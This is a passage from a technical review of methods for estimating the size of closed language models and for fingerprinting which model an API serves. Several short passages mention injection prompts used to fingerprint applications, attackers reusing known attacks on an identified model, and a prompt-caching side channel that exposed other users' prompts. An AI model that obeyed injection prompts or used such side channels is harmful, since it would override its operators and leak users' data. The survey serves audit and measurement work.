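Gao compared models from one developer and one generation. Across generations, the relation between size and most benchmark scores changes quickly. In 2024 Xiao and colleagues defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the number the model has. A model with 7 billion parameters that matches a 70-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 10. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three and a half months, a trend they called the densing law.

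At that rate, density grows about elevenfold in a year. An observer who calibrated a reasoning benchmark on last year's models could therefore overestimate a new model's size by about the same factor.

Li tested whether the same thing happens with obscure facts. If it did, scores on his questions should rise by about 15 percentage points a year among models of the same size. Across 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, scores rose by about 1.6 points a year, with a 95% interval from a slight fall to a rise of 4 points. A rise of 4 points a year would nearly double the estimated size, so a calibration could still mislead after a few years, but far less than one based on a reasoning benchmark.

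Li goes too far in calling this result a falsification of the densing law, because Xiao and colleagues measured general capability and did not claim that factual recall improves at the same rate. Factual recall couldn't improve at that rate for long, because a parameter that occupies 8 bits of memory can't store more than 8 bits of facts. Models can already store about 2 bits per parameter, so they would reach the limit after two doublings, or seven months.

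The drift is clearest on tests that require reasoning. For models of a given size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month, and size accounted for only about half the variation between models (*R*² = 0.52). On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, scores barely changed over time and size accounted for about 90% of the variation (*R*² = 0.90), though Li had scores for only ten models.

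Some regressions combine several benchmarks. R-bloggers' *How many parameters does GPT-5 have?* (2025) predicts the logarithm of the parameter count from scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and other tests, along with the model's family and whether it reasons before answering. Including the family is sensible, but a regression can account for how a family differs from others only if the size of at least one of its models is known. This regression also relies on reasoning benchmarks whose relation to size keeps changing.

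A purely factual benchmark avoids that problem. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, found that accuracy correlates strongly with the size of open models, but the rate of false answers doesn't. Kellogg (*Bluesky Thread*, 2025) quotes Artificial Analysis's conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro is probably "a very large model".

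Converting that accuracy to a parameter count is riskier. The Memo puts Gemini 3 Pro at around 3 trillion parameters, but that estimate comes from prices, chip supply and similar models. A good fit between scores and size shows only that the line matches the models used to draw it. When a closed model scores well above all of them, small errors in the slope become large errors in the estimated size.

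Two lines in Li's tables fit about equally well, but their estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro differ almost fivefold. His preferred version gives 7.3 trillion parameters. The version with a two-point penalty and the floor in place gives 34.5 trillion, with a slightly better fit (*R*² = 0.920). Li excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from his published estimates because it helped to define the sixth tier, which inflates its score.

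### Completing famous texts

Nikolić's method, from May 2026, measures how well a model has memorised 37 texts that almost every developer's training data contains, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*. He gives the model a fragment of 4 to 24 words, and it has to supply the next word. Because the texts are so common, Nikolić assumes that all models were trained on them about equally often, and that differences in accuracy mostly reflect size.

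For each text, he tested six fragment lengths at 100 random positions. He phrased each request in five ways and counted the answer as correct if any of the five was right. He also ran the test on four obscure recent works and subtracted each model's accuracy on these from its accuracy on the famous texts, which partly removes the effect of its general skill at predicting words. He kept the figures with and without this subtraction, which gives 37 × 6 × 2 = 444 numbers per model. Collecting them takes 123,000 requests.

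He then reduced the 444 numbers to one index, *z*, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most, without any information about their sizes. For 19 dense open models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters, he fitted the equation:

parameters in billions = 41.18 × *e*^(0.62*z*)

An increase of 1 in *z* multiplies the estimate by about 1.9. The *R*² was 0.95, and when he left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

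Nikolić also compared models in pairs. He calculated one model's average lead over the other on each text. If neither model were better, the lead on any text would be as likely to be negative as positive. His test flips the signs of these leads in many combinations and checks how often the total is at least as large as the real one. When the test indicated that one of two dense models was larger, it was correct about 90% of the time.

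For a model that might be a mixture of experts, he reports only a lower bound. The bound is half the equation's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beat, whichever is higher. He checked this on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, and every bound was below the true size. The bounds ranged from 11% of the true size for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro (111 billion parameters against 1 trillion) to 86% for WizardLM-2 8x22B.

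The second case came close to failing. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't recall more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so the equation shouldn't overestimate its size. But it estimated 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion, and the bound was valid only because of the halving. The method could also fail occasionally despite its 16 successes, since a method that was wrong 17% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 16 right.

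Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest bound, at 433 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each had a bound of 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model available for comparison. The bounds were 217 billion for GPT-5.3 Chat and 104 billion for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Among smaller models, they were 49 billion for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 billion for GPT-5.4 mini.

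GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both had a bound of 111 billion parameters, but they may still differ greatly in size. Four of the open models Nikolić tested, with true sizes of 397, 400, 424 and 1,000 billion, had the same bound because the largest model they clearly beat was Cohere's Command A, a dense model with 111 billion parameters. Nikolić takes the matching bounds of the two GPT models as a sign that OpenAI had stopped increasing the size of its models and was improving them in other ways, but his results on open models give little support to that interpretation.

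The bounds are also compatible with Li's much higher estimates, since a lower bound of 111 billion parameters for GPT-4.1 doesn't rule out 2.2 trillion. But the equation's estimate for GPT-4.1, before halving, is 122 billion, about a fifth of the lower end of Li's interval. If GPT-4.1 is a mixture of experts, the equation's estimate could be far too low, as it was for MiMo-V2-Pro, but if it is dense, at least one of the methods is badly wrong.

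### When knowledge is a poor guide to size

Both methods assume that the models have had similar chances to learn the material. Nikolić tested this by ranking the famous texts by how well each model completed them. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. The close agreement on famous texts supports the assumption, but it may also occur because some texts are easier to predict than others. The correlation for the obscure texts is also noisy because there were only four of them.

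The assumption is weaker for Li's questions, because whether a model knows a fact depends on how often its training data states it. Models know the founding years of academic journals much better than the journals' general prominence would suggest, and the founding years of towns much worse. A model is about twice as likely to know of a researcher with a distinctive name as one with a common East Asian name, even when their citation counts are similar. A developer could raise a model's score by training it on more academic papers, without adding parameters. On the revised test, about 63 more correct answers out of 1,311 would double the estimated size.

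Li's interval allows for some differences in training data, because the open models already differ in theirs. It doesn't allow for larger differences between a closed model's data and theirs. Specialised training can also erase knowledge. Nikolić excludes models built mainly for programming, because they may have lost much of their knowledge of literature.

Refusals can have a larger effect than any of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On Li's line, those scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. The newer model is much more likely to have been more cautious than 22 times smaller, since it declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor.

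Li's questions about researchers tell the model to admit it if it doesn't know the person, while one of Nikolić's five prompts asks for a best guess. The two methods disagree about two of Anthropic's smaller models. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, Li's score fell from 54.3% to 47.1%, while Nikolić's bound rose from 35 billion to 49 billion parameters. For a cautious model, Li's estimate is better read as a lower bound.

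Extra reasoning before an answer shouldn't help much with facts a model never stored, but it can help the model recall the facts it did store. Among 30 pairs in Li's tests, reasoning raised the score by 2.3 percentage points on average, which multiplies the estimated size by about 1.4. The changes ranged from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 17.3. That rise, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, multiplies the estimate by about 12 on Li's line, although both versions have the same parameters.

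Nikolić avoids this problem by testing only models that can answer without reasoning first. That rules out OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro models, and would rule out GPT-6 Astra too. Li's test works on these models, but the observer can't separate what they store from what reasoning helps them recall.

Correct answers don't indicate a model's size if it can use a search engine, because even a small model can look up the founding year of Eliot, Maine. Li infers that the models he tested weren't searching, since none got more than about 28% of the seventh tier right. The inference is reasonable for a model that searches every time, but a system that searched only occasionally could also score that low. An observer can turn off search where the API has a setting for it, but has to trust that the provider isn't adding retrieved text without disclosing it.

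## Estimating size from speed and price

A large model takes more computation to run than a small one, so a model's speed and price also give some evidence of its size. This evidence depends on the provider's chips, software and profit margin, which customers usually don't know. However, unlike the results of a factual knowledge test, it isn't affected by what the model learned or how often it declines to answer.

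### The memory limit on decoding

To generate each token, a server has to read every parameter the model uses for that token from memory, because the parameters don't fit in the chip's fast cache. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, can store 80 gigabytes of parameters in the memory beside its processor, but only about 50 megabytes in its on-chip cache. When the server handles only a few requests at once, reading the parameters takes much longer than the arithmetic.

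This puts a ceiling on decoding speed:

tokens per second ≤ (number of chips × bandwidth per chip) / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory, about 3.35 terabytes per second for an H100. Eight H100s that share a model's parameters can together read 26.8 terabytes per second. If the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, at one byte each, the chips read 200 gigabytes per token and can produce at most 134 tokens per second. Conversely, an observer who measures 134 tokens per second, and knows which chips the model runs on, how many there are, and how many bytes each parameter takes, can conclude that the model has at most 200 billion active parameters.

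Servers process requests in batches because a chip can use each parameter it reads for every request in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, includes this in a formula for a dense model on one chip with short prompts:

time per token = max(*pN*/*B*, 2*Nb*/*C*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the bandwidth, *b* the number of requests in the batch and *C* the number of operations the chip can do per second. Each parameter takes two operations per request, a multiplication and an addition. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the speed. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so reading and calculating take equal time at about 300 requests. Adding requests to the batch slows all of them only beyond that number.

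### How far the inferred size moves

An outsider who measures 134 tokens per second doesn't know which chips the provider uses or how it has set them up. The table shows how many active parameters would give that speed under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Active parameters at 134 tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Eight H100s, one byte per parameter | 200 billion |
| Two bytes per parameter | 100 billion |
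| Half a byte per parameter | 400 billion |
| Eight B200s, a newer chip with 8 terabytes per second | 478 billion |
| Batches of 600 requests | about 100 billion |
| Software that reaches only half the bandwidth | 100 billion |
| Speculative decoding that doubles the speed | 400 billion |
| B200s, half a byte and speculative decoding | 1,910 billion |
| H100s, two bytes and half the bandwidth | 50 billion |

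In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The server can then produce several tokens each time it reads the large model's parameters. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, reports that this can double a large model's speed without raising the cost or lowering the quality.

The estimates in the last two rows of the table differ by a factor of 38, although each assumption behind them is ordinary. The same uncertainty applies to current flagship models. GPT-6 Astra's speed of 54 tokens per second would allow at most about 500 billion active parameters if it runs on eight H100s with one byte per parameter. The limit would be 4.7 trillion on eight B200s with half a byte per parameter and speculative decoding.

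Mixture-of-experts models add another problem, because the number of parameters the server reads depends on the batch. Different requests generally use different experts. Qwen3 30B-A3B uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer for each token. If routing were random, a batch of 16 tokens would use 64% of the experts in a layer, and a batch of 64 would use 98%.

Suppose a model has 500 billion total parameters and 50 billion active ones, at one byte each. With a single request, eight H100s could generate up to 536 tokens per second. With a large batch, they would read nearly all 500 billion parameters at each step, and the limit would fall to about 54 tokens per second per request. Speed therefore reflects active parameters when batches are small and total parameters when they are large, but a customer doesn't know the batch size.

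### One model at two speeds

Providers can make a model faster by dividing it among more chips, but the chips then have to exchange results several times in each layer. Erdil adds this delay to the formula:

network delay = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1)

A dense model with 200 billion one-byte parameters and 80 layers would generate 116 tokens per second on eight H100s. Reading the parameters from memory takes 7.5 milliseconds per token, and the network adds 1.2. With more chips, each chip has less to read, but the network delay grows. Speed peaks at 206 tokens per second with 33 chips, when each token costs about 2.3 times as much to produce as with eight.

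A provider could sell these two configurations as standard and fast tiers of one model. An observer who applied the eight-chip ceiling to both would infer 231 billion parameters from the standard tier and 130 billion from the fast one. Both tiers would give the same answers, so the difference in speed would come entirely from the deployment.

The same happens when different companies run the same open model. Erdil found that his formula roughly matched the speeds of the fastest services for two Llama 3 models in 2024, but he had to leave out Groq, which runs models on custom chips with a different kind of memory.

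For dense models on well-chosen numbers of chips, Epoch AI found that speed falls roughly with the square root of the parameter count. For example, Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150. The larger model had almost nine times as many parameters but ran only 2.7 times slower.

Speed is a worse guide to size if it falls with the square root of size. The inferred size then varies with the inverse square of speed, so a speed measurement that is 20% too high makes the size estimate about 31% too low. Speed depends less on the chips than the simple ceiling suggests, because it rises only with the cube root of bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a model about 26% faster.

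### Epoch AI's estimates in 2024

Comparing a model with an earlier one from the same provider reduces the uncertainty. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used speeds and prices to estimate the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Erdil's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion |
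| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 | not given |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion |

Erdil started from the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI has not confirmed. He calculated how fast and how cheaply a provider could run smaller versions of GPT-4 on H200 chips at $3 per chip per hour. GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to run comfortably above 100 tokens per second and still leave OpenAI a profit. He warned that the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

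The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied more on an assumption about profit. According to Erdil, a highly optimised server might run even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, but only at breakeven. He assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, so Sonnet had to be considerably smaller. If Anthropic had sold Sonnet at cost, the same speed and price could have fit a model more than four times as large. Erdil also took into account that Sonnet barely slowed down with prompts of 100,000 tokens.

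Another reason to be cautious about the total parameter counts is that they are based on a scaled-down GPT-4, with the same share of parameters active for each token. If GPT-4o used a smaller share, it could have run at the same speed with more parameters in total.

Speed and price are better evidence that leading models shrank after GPT-4 than of how much they shrank. GPT-4o was about two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo and cost a third as much, and Erdil concluded that leading models had become roughly ten times smaller than GPT-4. New chips or better software could explain part of the improvement in speed and price, but probably not all of it. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are now outdated, and Erdil gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

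### What a price reveals

Price doesn't indicate size well, because providers don't charge a fixed margin over the cost of running a model, and that cost depends on how many customers are served at once as well as on size. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for renting an H100, eight of them cost $16 an hour. If they serve a model to 300 customers at 134 tokens per second each, a million tokens cost about 11 cents to produce. If they serve the same model to a single customer at that speed, a million tokens cost about $33.

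In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti tried to infer size from price alone. Using data from LLM Stats, a website that lists about 276 models, they compared input prices with parameter counts where these were public. They fitted a separate line for each year to the logarithms of price and size. The *R*² was 0.53 for 2024, 0.45 for 2025 and 0.58 for 2026, so price and size were related, but the lines left about half the variation unexplained. They then used the lines to estimate the sizes of closed models.

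| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.2 to 11.7 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5 to 38 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 144,560 trillion | 20,302 to 1,029,328 trillion |

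Premoli and colleagues say that the last figure is likely inaccurate and that the method works only within the range of its data. The other figures are also doubtful. The method estimates that GPT-5.2 is more than six times as large as GPT-5.4, even though it costs less. The estimates differ this much because GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and the method uses different lines for the two years. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get identical estimates because they have the same input price.

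The figures also conflict with other evidence. Li used the models' factual knowledge to estimate that GPT-5.4 has 1.1 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 has 1.6 trillion, and his interval doesn't overlap with the price-based one for either model. In 2024, Erdil thought a model with about 100 trillion parameters could sell for $3,000 per million output tokens. GPT-5.2, supposedly three quarters of that size, sells for $14. Chips have improved since 2024, but by less than a factor of 100.

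Part of the problem is that Premoli and colleagues fitted price as a function of size and then inverted the lines, which exaggerates differences in size when the fit is loose. On the 2025 line, the estimated size rises with about the cube of the price, so doubling the price multiplies the size by about eight. On the 2026 line, it multiplies the size by about four. Predicting size from price directly would have multiplied the slope by *R*², and doubling the price on the 2025 line would then have multiplied the estimate by only about 2.6.

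Profit margins distort the estimates in the same direction. Any company with suitable chips can host an open model, so competition keeps prices down. Erdil found that hosts of the two Llama 3 models charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. The developer of a closed model has no direct competition for that model and can charge more, so a line fitted to open models' prices will overestimate its size.

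On the 2026 line, a margin that made a closed model five times as expensive would make it appear 25 times as large. Correcting for a margin that size would lower the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 46 trillion parameters to about 1.8 trillion, close to Li's figure, though outsiders don't know what margin Anthropic charges. A company that sells below cost to win customers makes its model look smaller. On the same line, a 20% discount reduces the estimated size by 36%.

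### Estimating depth from the first token

The delay before the first token contains different information from decoding speed, because arithmetic takes up most of prefill. NightVision, the method of Ellis and colleagues that estimates a model's width from log-probabilities, uses this delay to estimate depth. It models the delay as

*T* ≈ β*Lℓ*²*d* + α

where *L* is the number of layers, *ℓ* the length of the prompt in tokens and *d* the width. The observer finds β and α by timing models whose design is public.

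The squared term comes from attention, which compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the prompt's length quadruples the number of comparisons. The rest of the work in a layer grows in proportion to the length. Attention therefore accounts for most of the computation only when prompts are long, above roughly 16,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B by the researchers' formula.

Ellis and colleagues timed each model at 24 prompt lengths, with 100 requests per length, and asked for only one token of output. They subtracted the time for a one-token prompt to remove fixed delays, and discarded the lengths too short for attention to dominate. The slope of the remaining times against *ℓ*²*d*, divided by β, gives the depth.

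Suppose a known model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. If a hidden model of the same width has a 25% higher slope, it has about 40 layers. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that comes to about 9.8 billion parameters. If the observer wrongly assumed a width of 2,048, the same delays would imply twice as many layers (80) and half as many parameters (about 4.9 billion).

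When the researchers used the true width, the average error for models with at least 3 billion parameters was about 53% for both depth and parameter count. Errors in size were much smaller for some models, at about 14% for Qwen2.5-7B and 18% for OLMo-3-7B. In another set of results, which used NightVision's own width estimates, the average errors were 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The depth estimates were more accurate in this second set even though the widths were less accurate, which suggests that these averages depend heavily on which models they include.

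For models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, the errors often exceeded 100%, probably because attention no longer took up most of the delay. The method also failed on two larger models from IBM's Granite family, which accept at most 4,096 tokens. For one of them, Granite 3.0 8B, attention would begin to take up most of the delay only at about 14,600 tokens.

The Qwen 3.5 models needed their own line. Some of their layers replace ordinary attention with a mechanism called DeltaNet, whose computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length rather than its square, so those layers hardly contribute to the slope. If only 8 of a model's 32 layers used ordinary attention, an observer using the standard line would conclude that it had about 8 layers. Ellis and colleagues suggest identifying a model's family before timing it, but that wouldn't help with a new closed model whose developer hadn't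 disclosed using such layers.

The conversion from depth to size also assumes a dense model. Even with the correct width and depth for Qwen3 30B-A3B, the default formula gives 3.2 billion parameters, which is close to the model's 3.4 billion active parameters but only about a tenth of its total. In their tests, the researchers took a model's true proportions from a registry when available, but an observer of a closed model would have to guess them.

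The 10 million tokens budgeted for timing would cost $80 at GPT-6.2 Astra's input price, compared with about $3.2 million for the log-probabilities that NightVision uses to estimate width. Larger budgets barely improved the results for the bigger models. The average error stayed at about 50% when the known models ran on H200s and the target on an A100, or the reverse. To correct for the difference in hardware, however, the observer needs timings for several models on the target's platform.

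Ellis and colleagues ran these tests on their own machines, one request at a time, and note that they haven't tried the method in varied serving environments. A commercial server also handles other customers' requests and may store prompts it has already processed. Because the researchers made their prompts by repeating a fixed passage, a server that stores prompts could skip most of the prefill after the first request. An observer would have to start each prompt with different text to prevent this.

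### What cached prompts reveal

Many requests begin with the same instructions or documents, so providers save the results of the attention calculations for one prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way. This practice, called prompt caching, shortens the delay before the first token.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters, so nobody else was likely to have sent it. They sent one prompt to get it into the cache, then a second with the same first 95% of letters but a different ending. They compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference as caching only if the chance of seeing it without caching was below one in 100 million.

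Researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, one user's prompt could speed up another user's request, so an attacker could in principle find out what other people had sent. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about this.

The test also revealed part of a model's design. In a decoder-only transformer, the kind that generates text in chatbots, each token attends only to earlier ones, so the server can reuse its results for the beginning of a prompt when the ending changes. In an encoder, each token also attends to later ones, so a different ending changes the results for the whole prompt and the server can't reuse them.

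This is unsurprising for chat models, since practically all are decoder-only. But providers also sell embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search, and these can have either design. Gu and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small responded faster to prompts that began the same way as an earlier prompt but ended differently, on both OpenAI's and Microsoft's APIs. This is good evidence that the model is decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

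Detecting caching indicates that a model is decoder-only, but failing to detect it doesn't rule that out. The researchers detected no caching for embedding models from Google, Cohere and Mistral, but those companies might have had decoder-only models and not cached prompts. The test also needs hundreds of requests because individual response times vary so much. More than half of the APIs included the server's own timing in their responses, often in undocumented fields, which made the test easier.

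### Signs of speculative decoding and hidden reasoning

Ordinary decoding takes about the same time for an easy token as for a hard one. With speculative decoding, predictable text arrives faster because the draft model guesses more of it correctly. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens at a time, and the large model accepts each with probability *a* until the first rejection, then supplies one token itself. The average number of tokens per pass is

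1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + *a*⁴

This gives 3.4 tokens if *a* is 0.8 and 1.4 if *a* is 0.3. A model could therefore reproduce a familiar poem more than twice as fast as it writes a list of random words. Such a difference under steady conditions is some evidence of speculative decoding and a reason to distrust size estimates based on the faster text. The slower text gives a better estimate, though the draft model still gets some of its tokens right.

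Hidden reasoning can also mislead an observer who estimates size from speed. At 54 tokens per second, a response with 3,000 reasoning tokens and 300 visible ones takes about a minute. Counting only the visible tokens would give a speed of about 5 tokens per second and make the model look 11 times larger under the simple memory ceiling.

If the API reports the number of reasoning tokens, an observer can compare it with the delay. If the 3,000 reasoning tokens took only 10 seconds, the server must have generated them at 300 tokens per second, worked on several lines of reasoning at once or reported the wrong number. The observer can't determine which from timing alone. If the API doesn't report the number of tokens, an observer can estimate it from the delay, as with GPT-6 Astra's 214-second wait, but only if the model reasons at the same speed as it answers.

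The amount of reasoning depends more on the task and the effort setting than on the model's size. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) cites a case in which one ordinary-looking prompt triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. A small model that reasons at length can take longer and cost more per answer than a large one that answers immediately.

### Three figures for GPT-4o

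Three of the methods have produced estimates of GPT-4o's size. The first version of Li's test of obscure facts gave about 720 billion parameters, Erdil's calculation from speed and price gave about 200 billion, and Nikolić's test of famous texts gave at least 111 billion.

These estimates overlap once their uncertainty is included. The estimate in Li's first version was uncertain by about a factor of three in each direction, which gives a range of 240 billion to 2.2 trillion parameters. Erdil's factor of two gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. A model with 240 to 400 billion parameters would fit both ranges and Nikolić's lower bound. But the overlap is a weak basis for a new estimate, because Li's range comes from the version whose scoring code contained an error and Erdil's is an informal judgement.

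A mixture-of-experts design could also explain the gap. Li's score follows the total number of parameters. Erdil's figure is also a total, but he got it by assuming that GPT-4o had GPT-4's proportions. If GPT-4o had many more experts than a scaled-down GPT-4 and used only a few for each token, it could have stored as much knowledge as a typical model with 720 billion parameters and still run as fast as Erdil's 200-billion-parameter model. Nikolić's bound is compatible with both figures.

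Other explanations are just as plausible. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on more text about obscure subjects than the developers of open models used, which would make Li's figure too high. It may also have had faster software or accepted a lower profit margin than Erdil assumed, which would make his figure too low. The estimates may also be for different versions of GPT-4o, since OpenAI released several and Erdil used the speed of the one from November 2024.

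## Recognising which model is answering

An observer who can name the model behind an API can look up its properties instead of estimating them one by one. If the answers come from Llama 3.1 8B, the observer can find its width, depth and parameter count, along with other people's test results and reports of its weaknesses. For a closed model, the observer can still find benchmark scores, prices and published size estimates.

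*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) points out that knowing which model is answering helps attackers, who can reuse attacks that work on that model. It also helps auditors find companies that run a model commercially in breach of its licence. Customers want to know whether a reseller is charging them for an expensive model while running a cheap one.

A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's responses that distinguishes it from other models. It comes from the model's ordinary behaviour, unlike a watermark, which a developer adds on purpose. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that conclusions from fingerprint evidence are generally probabilistic.

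How hard it is to recognise a model depends on what the observer wants to know. Choosing from a list of known models is easiest, because the observer only has to find the closest match. To notice that the true model isn't on the list, the observer must also decide how close a match has to be. To check a provider's claim about which model is answering, the observer needs reference responses from only the claimed model, and must decide how much difference to tolerate.

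### Eight prompts

LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese published in 2025, sends eight fixed prompts to an application. A trained neural network compares the answers with those of known models and picks the closest match. According to Li's summary, LLMmap was more than 95% accurate across 42 model versions.

Some of LLMmap's fixed prompts are injection prompts, which try to override an application's instructions. Li and colleagues warn that a safety filter may block these prompts.

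Fingerprints taken from a model's text are also less reliable than those taken from its weights. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, attribute this to the model's nonlinear functions, which compress information about its parameters. They propose replacing words in a prompt with near-synonyms and measuring how much the answer changes. For a single unit with output *Y* = *f*(*WX* + *K*), they prove that the rate of change, d*Y*/d*X*, carries at least four times as much information about the weight *W* as *Y* does, as measured by a statistic called Fisher information.

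The proof relies on an approximation and treats the input *X* as random, whereas an auditor chooses the input. The method also estimates rates of change from ordinary answers, so it can't extract more information than those answers contain. The theorem supports comparing answers to similar prompts, but it doesn't show that text can be as good evidence as the weights.

### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. GPT-4o varied more, answering mainly 42, 37 or 57.

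Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks, including naming a colour and flipping a coin, in four languages. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44. He compared models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where *p* and *q* are the two models' answer probabilities and *H* is entropy:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − [*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*)]/2

This equals the mutual information between one answer and the model's identity, if the two models are equally likely. It is 0 bits when both models give each answer with the same probability, and 1 bit when their answers never overlap. If one model always says 42 and the other says 42 half the time and 47 the other half, it is 0.31 bits.

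For a single question, the median divergence between different models was 0.489. Small samples inflate this figure, since even two halves of one model's answers had a median divergence of 0.075.

To check a claim, an auditor compares the endpoint (a particular provider's service for a model) with the reference and rejects the claim if their average divergence exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is set so that both kinds of error are equally common, an auditor using all 40 combinations of task and language rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, both error rates are 10.6%.

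That rate may be too high to justify accusing a provider. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, the full test will catch about 46 of them and also flag about 69 that serve the right model. The false claims in Bruckner's test covered all pairs of models, so a provider that substitutes a close relative of the claimed model would probably be harder to catch.

Parikh gets more from each answer by using the frequency of that particular answer. His questions include "Name a smell" and "Name a villain". For each of 94 models, he adds up the following score over all the answers:

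log[(*n* + 0.1)/(*N* + 0.1*V*)]

Here *n* is how often the model gave that answer in earlier samples, *N* is the number of samples and *V* is the number of different answers across all the models, plus one. The model with the highest total is the best match. The 0.1 prevents one unexpected answer from ruling a model out.

Suppose *V* is 20, and one model named "petrichor" as a smell six times out of eight while another never did. A new answer of "petrichor" then scores log(6.1/10) for the first model and log(0.1/10) for the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 61.

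| Questions, with one answer each | Exact model identified | Family identified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

In a separate comparison using 66 of the questions, this score identified the model from forty answers 92% of the time, compared with only 65% for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. One answer per question is too little to estimate a distribution, but an answer that few models give can still help identify the model.

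Unlike Bruckner, Parikh included models that always reason before answering, such as GPT-6 Astra. One-word answers can therefore identify flagship models whose width the log-probability methods probably couldn't estimate.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) tests only whether an API's responses follow the same distribution as those of a trusted copy. The auditor collects a set of responses from each and measures how similar responses are within each set and between the two sets. If the API runs the same model in the same way, responses from different sets should be about as similar as responses from the same set. According to Li, about ten samples per prompt were enough to show that 11 of 31 APIs for Llama models deviated from Meta's reference weights.

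The 11 providers had not necessarily substituted another model, since storing the weights with fewer bits or adding text before the customer's prompt also changes the distribution. Parikh cites *AgentProv* (2026), in which the test rejected genuine models 67% of the time when their prompts contained added instructions. The test is therefore better at detecting a change than at identifying its cause.

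### Recognising a model at work

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs tests through a program called a harness. The harness adds its own instructions, so a fingerprint from direct conversation with the model may not work on the agent. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead identify the model by how it goes about a task.

The LIDAR method uses three small programming tasks, each in a normal and an altered version. One alteration adds an instruction to run the tests before finishing. Another makes the first test run fail with a temporary error, and the third adds a test that contradicts the user's instructions. From the six runs, the software extracts 272 measurements, such as whether the agent checked its work after the final edit. On one task, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied, while Kimi K2.7 also reread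 the edited file and MiniMax M3 ran the tests.

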